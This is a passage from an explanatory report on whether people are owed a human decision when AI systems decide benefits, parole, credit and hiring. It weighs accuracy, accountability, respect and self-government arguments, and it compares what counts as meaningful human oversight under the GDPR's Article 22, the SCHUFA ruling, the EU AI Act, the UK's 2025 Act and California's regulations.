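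The press release describes no group whose case a judge decided without AI, so we can't tell from the result whether explanations close the gap between decisions made with and without it. Fewer appeals also aren't always an improvement. If the AI's recommendation was wrong, an explanation that reassures the losing party could leave the mistake uncorrected.

### Someone to answer for the decision

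Nyilasy and colleagues argue that when a moral decision causes harm, people want someone they can question and hold responsible, which is difficult if a machine made the decision. In a study by Bosri and colleagues, one participant similarly feared that wrong information could enter a system unnoticed, and another feared that nobody could understand a risk score well enough to appeal against it.

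The earlier experiments did not vary who would answer for an error, so they cannot show how much of the objection comes from wanting someone to be answerable. A newer study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), gives indirect evidence. Its 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. Participants again saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if that person examined the case only minimally.

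Participants do not seem to have mainly wanted a human to think hard about the case, since minimal scrutiny satisfied them no less than closer scrutiny. Minimal scrutiny may have satisfied them because a judge who signs the decision can still take the blame for it. Participants may also have assumed that he would step in if something looked wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the judge's role the same and vary only whether he faces consequences for a mistake.

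The effect was complete among White and conservative participants, but not in every group. In Bosri and colleagues' prison scenario, people from minority groups also found the automated system less acceptable than others did, although the difference was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. People with less reason to trust the officials in charge may find human approval less reassuring, but neither result establishes this.

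### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The preference for human decisions is much better established than any explanation for it. Chen and colleagues found the fairness gap in 2020 and again in a larger sample in 2021, and several of the same researchers found it in the 2026 study. Bosri and colleagues, a different team using a different method, found a similar preference in hiring and mortgages in data from 2025. The preference therefore persisted after chatbots became familiar, although the vignettes still describe an unnamed algorithm rather than a system participants have used.

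The explanations have been tested less. Bigman and Gray found that how much of a mind people thought the machine had helped to explain their objection to it making decisions about parole, surgery and drone strikes. But this evidence comes only from their own studies, which used fictional computers and online participants, and most of which paid 20 or 30 cents. Longoni, Newman, Lee, Castelo and their co-authors all published before ChatGPT existed, so their conclusions about what people think machines can't do may be out of date. The finding that most people choose a clearly more accurate machine has some independent support from a similar result by Kramer and co-authors, which Bigman and Gray cite.

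### Which objections would a better system remove?

The table groups the causes by what an institution could do about them. Researchers have tested some of these remedies in experiments, including side-by-side success rates, an emotional voice, hearings and explanations. The other remedies are inferences from people's stated objections.

| Reason for objecting | What might remove it | What would probably remain |
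|---|---|---|
| The AI may be wrong | Error rates shown beside those of human decision-makers | Doubts where nobody agrees on the right answer |
| It cannot think well enough | A more capable AI | Little, if people notice the improvement |
| It cannot feel | No known remedy, since an emotional voice did not help | Most of the objection |
| It ignores my circumstances | Better data and a chance to add facts | Facts that nobody thought to ask about |
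| It reduces me to numbers | Reasons that address the person's own case | An objection to being scored at all |
| The task needs human skill | Limiting the AI to applying agreed rules | Questions of character, blame and values |
| Nobody listens to me | A hearing and an interpretable decision | The lead of a human who offers the same |
| Nobody is responsible | A named official who answers for errors | A wish for the decision-maker itself to bear the blame |

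An institution that misjudges why people object can spend money on the wrong remedy. Suppose Carol's council replaces its system with one that makes half as many mistakes. A claimant who feared an error has less to worry about, but one who wanted to explain her December payslip still has nobody to tell. Adding a short interview to the old system could satisfy her and would cost less. Neither change would satisfy a claimant who believes that only another person should decide whether she can pay her rent, a belief that may be right or wrong regardless of how many people share it.

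## Is the demand for a human decision justified?

The demand for a human decision is partly justified. Good arguments support human control over the rules and values behind social decisions, and access to a human when someone's case does not fit the rules. These arguments do not show that a human must decide every case, and insisting on a human decision may sometimes hurt the people it is meant to protect.

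### The accuracy argument

The case against the demand is short:

- Decisions about people should be as accurate and fair as possible.
- Some algorithms decide more accurately and fairly than humans.
- Where they do, insisting on a human harms the people who face the decision.

The best-known evidence that algorithms can do better than people comes from bail hearings, where a judge must predict what a defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared American judges' decisions with a machine-learning program's predictions. A key problem was that judges appeared to give weight to details that predict nothing. Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors, writes that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. Different judges also treat similar defendants very differently, and a single judge's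 decisions vary from day to day.

Sentencing is inconsistent too. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow sentencing guidelines. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) cites research which found that differences between judges then doubled, and that a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer.

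Comparing judges with a program is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man who threatened a witness in the corridor. A program that knows nothing of the threat would release him, but because he was jailed, any crime he might have committed is missing from the records and can't be counted against the program. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the program predicts. Still, some algorithms plausibly predict better than judges. Huq cites an estimate that machine-led decisions could cut repeat offending among released domestic-violence defendants from 20% to 10%, though he notes that critics doubt whether anyone can predict an individual's violence.

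Showing that an AI is fairer than a human is harder than showing that it is more accurate, because common measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 50 of the 100 prisoners in group A would reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B. A tool labels 50 people in group A and 20 in group B as high-risk, and in both groups 80% of those labelled would reoffend. But the tool has wrongly labelled 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 20%, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters. Huq accepts this, but adds that a human who makes more mistakes wouldn't solve the problem either.

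The conclusion also follows only if accuracy and fair outcomes are all that people are owed.

### Is the demand just a bias?

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) reviews research on it. In one of the reviewed studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often choose human forecasts over algorithmic ones, even though the algorithms are frequently more accurate. Other studies found that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm when it makes a mistake and more readily excuse the same mistake in a human. If parole applicants judge this way, they could reject the decision-maker that makes fewer mistakes.

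Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, called algorithm appreciation, in 2019. According to Protte and Mir Djawadi, people were more likely to follow identical advice when it came from an algorithm than from a human. Control over the algorithm may explain some of the difference between studies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report in the title of a 2018 paper, cited in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly.

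Both lines of research mostly study people who use a forecast for their own purposes and can adjust or ignore it, whereas a parole applicant cannot adjust or ignore a program's decision. We therefore can't conclude much from people's aversion to advice, or their appreciation of it, about how they should feel about being judged. The usual definition of algorithm aversion also includes Carol if she believes the council's system is more accurate than a caseworker but still objects to it, even though she has made no mistake about its performance.

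Protte and Mir Djawadi's own experiment is closer to a situation in which people are judged. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it, and higher reports paid more money. A human or a machine might then check the report and impose a penalty. People cheated about equally with either checker when the rules for checking were clear, but exaggerated more with the machine when the rules were vague. Accuracy measured while humans made the decisions may therefore not hold after a machine takes over, because the people being judged may behave differently.

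Two invented cases help to test the arguments for a human decision. In the first, an AI that has proven better than a parole board at predicting who will reoffend decides alone. In the second, an official at Carol's council applies a fixed rule, telling her that her average income is over the limit and that he cannot make an exception. Anyone who objects to the official as well as the AI wants more than a human decision-maker, because the official is human but exercises no judgement.

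### Someone must answer for the decision

The accountability argument starts from the premise that whoever has power over others should have to explain how they use it, take the blame for mistakes and face removal. Nothing happens to an AI when somebody blames it, so a human must decide. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) applies this reasoning to a "Non-Delegable Core" of government decisions, which are legitimate only if a human with authority takes part in making them. The accountability argument doesn't assume that an AI would decide badly, unlike Weizenbaum's 1977 argument that computers lack compassion and wisdom.

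Opponents of the demand for a human decision can argue that it is enough for humans to write the rules, because whatever a machine decides within those rules is then a human decision. For example, a transport minister is accountable for speed cameras without looking at every photograph.

But the people who write a rule cannot answer for questions they left open. The councillors who set the income limit never considered whether Carol's December was untypical. Complex software also makes it easy to obscure who was responsible. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) therefore wants institutions to be able to trace whose choices led to a system's decision and who authorised those people to make them.

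The parole AI can pass this test if a named official chose it, can suspend it and can lose his job over its failures. The man who reads out the rule fails because he didn't make the rule and couldn't depart from it, so Carol would be wrong to blame him. Accountability therefore requires an institution that can be held responsible, but it requires a human to decide only where the rules leave something to judgement.

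### A person is owed reasons

According to the respect argument, someone who loses a thing that matters to her is owed reasons from someone able to understand them. On this view, reasons produced by an AI do not meet this requirement because the AI cannot understand them. Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who calls giving reasons "a way of showing respect for the subject" and of opening a conversation.

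AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan for an AI tool intended to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool would read the hearing transcript and documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the recommendation. The claimant would receive a referee's decision, but the reasoning in it might not come from any person.

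Huq doubts that humans are more respectful than machines. An official may rank a claimant in minutes, expose her failings to a stranger or dislike her, so she may prefer an impersonal machine. He also points out that states constantly act without giving reasons, such as when the police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

Many decisions go unexplained, but that may only be a reason to explain more of them. Huq's point about humiliation is harder to answer, because it means that a claimant can be treated less respectfully when a human replaces a machine. Yet a claimant who prefers a machine may still want reasons she can question. A human can give her these without having made the decision, provided he has examined the case and accepts the reasons as his own. The parole AI does not meet this need if the prisoner receives only a score. The council official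 does slightly better, because he can explain the income limit, but he cannot respond to what Carol tells him about December.

### Rules miss relevant facts

The premises of the argument from individual judgement are that justice requires deciding each case on its merits, that any rule or model fixed in advance will omit facts that matter, and that only a human can recognise such a fact when it arises. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice in this sense. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, considers predictive algorithms incompatible with individualised justice because their authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

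Huq replies that designers can give an algorithm facts about the individual, while human officials often generalise. Many laws also deliberately list the facts that count, so a fact outside the list would change nothing, whether a person or an algorithm decided. And as Binns himself points out, discretion creates a new inequality if human judgement reaches some cases and not others.

These objections have less force where the law allows exceptions, as Carol's council does for untypical months. The argument is also stronger for decisions about blame than for predictions. Huq gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who knows only this can reasonably guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend who looks at it has evidence that depends on its actual colour. If courts convicted people on statistics alone, obeying the law would not protect them, so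 the threat of punishment would no longer deter. Huq thinks this matters more to the state than to the defendant, though it may matter just as much to an innocent defendant.

The premise that only humans can recognise an unexpected fact may not stay true. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes algorithms as following predetermined rules and unable to adapt to new circumstances. That description fits a risk score, but a language model could read Carol's letter about the double shifts and identify December as unusual. If such systems handled exceptions as well as good caseworkers do, the argument would justify requiring judgement, but not necessarily human judgement.

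A parole AI that is more accurate on average than human officials can still fail to take account of a prisoner's circumstances. If an accident paralysed a prisoner last week but his record has not been updated, the AI may classify him as a danger to the public and keep him in prison. An official who only applies a rule based on averages fails in the same way, because he also ignores the prisoner's circumstances.

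### People should govern themselves

The self-government argument holds that people should make the decisions they live under, or authorise the people who make them. If an AI settles what a community owes its members, the community loses some of its power. A chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares decision-making by AI with technocracy, or rule by experts, which also promises efficient results while moving decisions away from citizens and their representatives.

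Lazar asks three questions about power: whether its results are good, whether those who hold it follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to hold it. An AI's accuracy bears mainly on the first question. Lazar argues that people have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator.

Against this, a sick person would rather have a poorly understood treatment than a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar thinks medicine is unusual because trials can show whether a treatment works, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. A state that detains someone may have different interests from his, and no trial can establish what that particular person would have done if free.

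A harder objection is that voters could authorise an AI, just as they authorise officials they never elected. Lazar replies that people can authorise only what they can check and withdraw. He imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order carries any authority. Software can make a lack of authority similarly hard to detect. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system averaged benefit recipients' incomes and sent out thousands of debt notices, using a method that Lazar says was already unconstitutional.

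An AI could therefore decide parole cases if elected representatives set the level of risk the public should accept, could see how the system applied it, and could withdraw the system. The official who reads out the rule easily meets this standard if an elected council made the rule. Self-government requires humans to decide on rules and values, such as how much a library is worth, but not to decide every case under them.

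| Argument | Accurate parole AI | Official who reads out a rule | What the argument requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Passes if a person or body answers for it | Fails unless the rule's authors answer for it | An answerable institution |
| Respect | Fails if it gives only a score | Passes in part | Reasons, and a human who can discuss them |
| Individual judgement | Fails when it misses a relevant fact | Fails | Someone able to make exceptions, human for as long as humans do this better |
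| Self-government | Passes if the public controls its aims and can withdraw it | Passes if the public's representatives made the rule | Human decisions about rules and values |

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq accepts that machines should not make decisions with an ethical element, at least for the foreseeable future, but he objects to a general right to have a human decide. Engineers choose a system's aims and training data, so every machine decision already involves humans. A meaningful right would have to require a human to step in after the machine has classified somebody, and Huq thinks this will often make decisions worse.

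Huq considers Catherine Taylor, an American who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, until one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to show the need for human review, but Huq also imagines claimants, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who were correctly refused and appeal with false information. The official cannot easily tell these claimants from those who, like Catherine Taylor, were wrongly refused.

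Suppose, for example, that 20 people whom the council wrongly refused appeal, along with 60 whom it rightly refused. An official who judges 80% of appeals correctly reverses 16 wrongful refusals and wrongly grants 12 claims, a net gain of four correct decisions. If he is right only 70% of the time, he reverses 14 wrongful refusals and wrongly grants 18 claims, so the appeals add four errors overall. Huq concludes that effort should go into testing and repairing the system, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision.

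This count treats both errors as equal, although a family that loses its home suffers more than a council that overpays one claim. Huq partly answers this by arguing that money paid to someone undeserving could have gone to someone in need. His evidence that humans make things worse also comes largely from officials who overrode risk scores. Those officials may have known nothing that the tool missed, whereas Carol's appeal gives the official reviewing it a new fact about December.

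Repairing the system also doesn't help the person it has already refused. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, as well as regulation of whole systems. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that poor human decisions don't imply that machines would do better, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* accepts that a general right may be unwise, but argues that ethical and contextual decisions need human judgement.

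The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, finds that the European right has achieved none of its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He still wants more human agency, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop" so they can shape and contest automated decisions.

### How much should a mistaken preference count?

Some of the demand probably rests on error. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, far more people chose the computer when they saw that its success rate was higher than the doctor's. An institution that gives in to such a preference can do harm. Huq reports that in 2018, after community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and that the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

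If people demand a human decision because they are mistaken about accuracy, officials should show them the evidence before making that demand law. But evidence cannot correct a preference that rests on a value, such as the view that another person's freedom should depend on someone who can be held to account. Officials have no special expertise that would entitle them to overrule such a preference.

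Ignoring people's preference for a human decision has drawbacks even if that preference is mistaken. Abiri argues that whether people comply voluntarily and policies last depends on whether people recognise the authority as rightful, so even a system that works well can provoke resistance. Shany (2023) found that advocates of new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Public support therefore helps the case for a right to a human decision, but advocates also need moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

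The preference for human decisions might also change. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese predicts that people may one day demand machine decisions, especially if human ones take years. He notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute system are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. In the Swiss surveys, however, support for human-only decisions rose between 2022 and 2023, and customers' reactions to automated refund disputes are weak evidence of how people would view automated parole decisions.

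It also matters who bears the consequences of preferring a human decision. If Carol chooses a caseworker over an overnight answer, she waits nine weeks herself. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* proposed this kind of choice, letting people opt out of automated systems in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate". A prisoner who chooses a lenient board over a more accurate AI passes some of the risk to strangers. And a voter who insists on human judges at every bail hearing may cause harmless defendants to be jailed, even if he never faces a judge himself.

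## When does a human's involvement count as meaningful?

A human's involvement in a decision is meaningful if that person could have decided the particular case differently, and for a reason. An official who approves every refusal can meet this standard if he would have stopped a wrong one, but an official who overturns refusals at random does not, because nothing about the cases explains his choices.

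The test concerns what a person could have done, so we cannot tell whether the prison validators in Catalonia pass it just from how often they agree with the program. Someone who watches a system and deliberately leaves a correct result alone still vouches for that result, because she would have prevented a defective one.

This last point comes from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which also distinguishes two positions a human can hold. A human is a "gate" if no result can take effect without their approval, and a "switch" if results take effect by default but they can stop or change them. An officer is a gate if Carol's refusal waits in a queue until he signs it, and a switch if the letter goes out on Friday unless he objects. A gate who signs everything without reading it fails the test, while a switch who reads every file can pass.

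### Five conditions

The officer who checks Carol's refusal is meaningfully involved only if he has the authority to reach a different result. He also needs information about her claim and the competence to judge it, so that he can base his decision on reasons. Finally, he needs time for her file and the willingness to use it, so that he actually considers her case.

In each row of the table, the officer lacks one condition and has the other four:

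| Missing condition | What happens to Carol's claim |
|---|---|
| Authority | He sees that December was untypical, but the software only lets him add a comment, and the refusal goes out anyway |
| Information | He could overturn the refusal, but his screen shows an average of £1,850 and nothing about double shifts |
| Competence | He reads about the double shifts, but nobody has taught him that he may leave out an untypical month |
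| Time | Her explanation is on page six, and he has 200 refusals to check in an eight-hour day, or under two and a half minutes for each |
| Willingness | He knows the refusal is wrong, but his manager counts every overturned refusal against him, so he lets it stand |

Carol gets the same letter every time, and the council could truthfully tell her that an officer had reviewed her claim. Meeting one condition especially well does not make up for failing another. For example, a training course will not help an officer whose software has no way to reverse a refusal.

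In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an invented hospital where doctors review treatment plans from an AI called DocBot. Patients may expect a doctor to explain a diagnosis she understands no better than they do, or to change one she has no authority to change.

An official's information and competence are harder to check than they look, because both can come from the AI. Baum and Laux compare a judge who weighs a risk score against her own view of a case with a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care. After long use, the clinician has learnt to detect danger the way the system does. She can still overrule it, but she is likely to miss the same dangers. An experienced reviewer can therefore become a weaker check over the years, even if she keeps the same job and full authority.

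Willingness means being ready to change a result when the case calls for it, not being eager to disagree. Some people override a system just to feel needed. An officer who grants Carol's claim for that reason has helped her only by luck, and the next claimant might lose a benefit for the same reason.

### How the conditions compare with effective oversight

Researchers in law, philosophy, psychology and computer science reached a similar list from a different starting point. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four conditions:

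- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation, the possible interventions and their consequences
- self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly

Causal power corresponds to authority but also covers practical obstacles. Even if a manager has given the officer full authority to stop a refusal, the officer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken. Information and competence both contribute to epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they see it as making the four conditions more likely to be met. They treat time the same way, since a person with only seconds to react may not be able to understand a warning or press the button.

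Their account divides willingness into good intentions and self-control. The officer who is afraid of his manager has the wrong intentions. An officer whose mind wanders because the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on has good intentions but lacks self-control. The distinction matters because the council would have to change how it rewards the frightened officer but redesign the bored officer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, accepts that designers may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

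According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. This complicates the argument that a human must decide so that someone can answer for the decision. If a council gives an officer two minutes per file and names him on the decision letter, people can blame him, but he may not be responsible for what he had no chance to notice.

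The two accounts differ on cases that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a tool could select which outputs an overseer reviews. In hiring, for example, the overseer could skip applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. This might reduce the total number of errors, and the oversight could then count as effective under their account. But if the tool classifies Carol's refusal as obviously fair, no person could have changed it for any reason. An institution can therefore have effective oversight of a system without meaningful human involvement in a particular person's case.

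### Article 22 and the score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

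An organisation may still fully automate such a decision, but only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

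If any human contribution means that a decision is not "solely" automated, an organisation can escape Article 22 by paying someone to click through approvals. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reviews this criticism and quotes the response in 2017 guidance from European data-protection authorities, which said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The guidance also calls for someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. This covers authority, competence, information and part of willingness, but leaves open how much time the person needs.

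A second way out is to divide the work between two companies, so that one calculates a score and the other makes the decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and added that its clients made the decisions.

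The court held that SCHUFA's score could itself be the decision. It reasoned in three steps, one for each condition in Article 22:

- The word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability about someone's ability to pay.
- SCHUFA produced the score by automated processing alone.
- The score affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

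The judges also looked at what would happen if they ruled the other way. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to OQ, because the score would not count as a decision. The bank would have to explain its decision to her but generally couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The court left the German court to determine whether German law contains a valid exception, according to the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

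The outcome in SCHUFA depended on how strongly the bank relied on the score, not on whether its employee could have decided otherwise. The evidence of reliance was how often a low score led to a refusal. A careful loan officer might examine every file and still refuse almost everyone with a low score, because the score is usually right. She would pass the test of meaningful involvement, but SCHUFA's score might still count as a decision. This helps OQ, because she could demand an explanation from the company that has one. The judgment leaves open how strong the reliance must be, and whether the same reasoning applies when one organisation both calculates and uses the score.

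#### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaigners, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states no longer included the change.

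The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the position's main changes to the GDPR and does not mention Article 22. That fits EDRi's account, though a summary can leave things out. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, and Parliament and the Council must still agree a text with the Commission. The existing Article 22 applies until they do.

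### Article 14 and the duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and health care. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Sterz and colleagues quote the list of what an overseer must be able to do, from the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

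- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together, the two articles cover authority, information and competence far more explicitly than Article 22 does.

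Still, they have gaps. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 refers to understanding the system's output but not its input. This matters in Carol's case because the output is a correct average and the problem is that nobody entered anything about the double shifts. The Act also barely covers the overseer's intentions, although Sterz and colleagues think its heavy penalties encourage organisations to comply. Time is not on the list, so an overseer with 200 files a day would have to argue that "support" includes enough hours to read them.

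Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22, because a well-prepared switch can prevent more harm than a gate who approves everything. This is persuasive if the comparison is with the bare wording of Article 22, but less so once the regulators' guidance rules out token gestures. Article 14 also gives the decision subject no right to have a person consider her case. It allows the AI to decide as long as somebody can step in. In-Mind criticises the article for concentrating on risk and neglecting other things that people may want from a human, such as an explanation or a chance to contest the decision. (Baum and Laux both worked on the In-Mind article and Baum is also one of Sterz's co-authors, so these are not three independent views.)

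Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people. Article 86 lets someone significantly affected by such a decision ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers AI-assisted human decisions as well as fully automated ones.

Employers and public bodies have longer to prepare for these rules than legislators first planned. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. On 7 May 2026, Digital Policy Alert records, negotiators provisionally agreed on new dates. The EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2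 August 2028. The first applies to uses such as hiring, and the second to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### The United Kingdom allows first and reviews later

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into law the regulators' idea that a token human is not enough. The Act does not list conditions for meaningful involvement, but it requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A minister can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

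At the same time, Parliament reversed the default rule on solely automated decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that organisations may now make such decisions unless they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. When they do make them, they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. According to the paper, organisations may now automate most consumer credit scores and predictions of reoffending.

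Critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* fear that the Act will encourage token human involvement. If a council can persuade a regulator that its officer was meaningfully involved, these safeguards no longer apply to Carol. She also loses the right to meaningful information about the system's logic, which the Act now limits to decisions covered by the safeguards. Organisations in the EU have a similar incentive to add a token human, but they risk breaking a prohibition, whereas UK organisations risk having failed to offer a review.

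### California's three-part test

Regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency finalised in 2025 come closest to spelling out the conditions. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and health care. A business avoids them if a human is involved, but only a human who does three things counts. The person must:

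- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The first part of the test concerns competence, the second information, and the third authority. The second part also requires the person to have used the information, so someone who could have read the file but didn't would fail. The regulations do not set a minimum time, though nobody can analyse an application in five seconds. They also do not directly address the case of an employee who analyses the file properly but then accepts the machine's output because he fears his manager.

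If no such human is involved, the business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached the result and, in many cases, let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse it when they use the technology only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, provided it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations gave businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply.

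### One job application under four sets of rules

Suppose the employer in the earlier example, whose recruiter reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications, hires this way in Dublin, Leeds and Sacramento, using its own ranking program and no outside scores. Tom comes 300th because he spent two years out of work caring for his father, and the program has learnt to rank people with gaps in employment lower. The employer could reject him without anyone opening his application. It could have a recruiter click "reject" after five seconds, which would take about 80 minutes for all 950 people outside the top 50. Or a recruiter who can shortlist Tom could spend four minutes reading his application, which would take more than 63 hours for the whole group.

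| Rules | Nobody opens it | Five-second click | Four-minute reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Probably the same, since the click is a token gesture | Probably outside Article 22 |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Possible if trained overseers can intervene | The click alone does not make oversight effective | Possible, with the same duties |
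| UK Act of 2025 | Allowed, with safeguards | Probably the same | Outside the safeguards |
| California regulations | Covered by the regulations | Covered, because nobody analysed the application | Outside the regulations if the recruiter meets all three parts |

Tom's legal position differs most between the three cities when nobody opens his application. In Dublin, the employer may reject him this way only if an exception applies. It might argue that full automation is necessary to process 1,000 applications, but that would be hard to defend if it could hire two more recruiters for a week. Relying on consent is also doubtful if applicants who refuse have no other way to apply. In Leeds, the employer needs no exception, and Tom has to ask if he wants a human involved. In Sacramento, he may be unable to insist on a human, because the employer can rely on the exception for hiring.

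None of these rules guarantees that a human will decide Tom's case. Article 22 comes closest because it prohibits full automation in principle and, where an exception for a contract or consent applies, gives him a review on request and information about the logic involved. The UK Act gives him notice and a review on request. The AI Act gives him notice and an explanation but no review. California gives him notice, an explanation on request and sometimes a way to opt out or appeal.

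If a recruiter spends four minutes reading Tom's application, Tom has had the human judgement that most people say they want, but he loses most of these rights. Only the AI Act still entitles him to an explanation. Losing the other rights makes sense if the recruiter's reading was good enough to replace them as safeguards. But if the recruiter looked at the gap, saw the low rank and agreed with it without wondering what Tom had been doing for two years, nobody has properly reconsidered his application, and he has no right to ask for that.

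Tom also can't tell which of the three things happened, because he receives the same email in each case. The employer can, since its software probably records who opened the application and for how long. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows the principles of data protection, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case, so a regulator could ask for those records. If they showed that the recruiter had the application open for five seconds, that would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Four minutes would have given him time to notice the mistake, but wouldn't show that he was likely to notice it.

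## Do human reviewers catch the errors people expect them to catch?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but they miss many others and sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. Even reviewers with authority, training and time make these mistakes.
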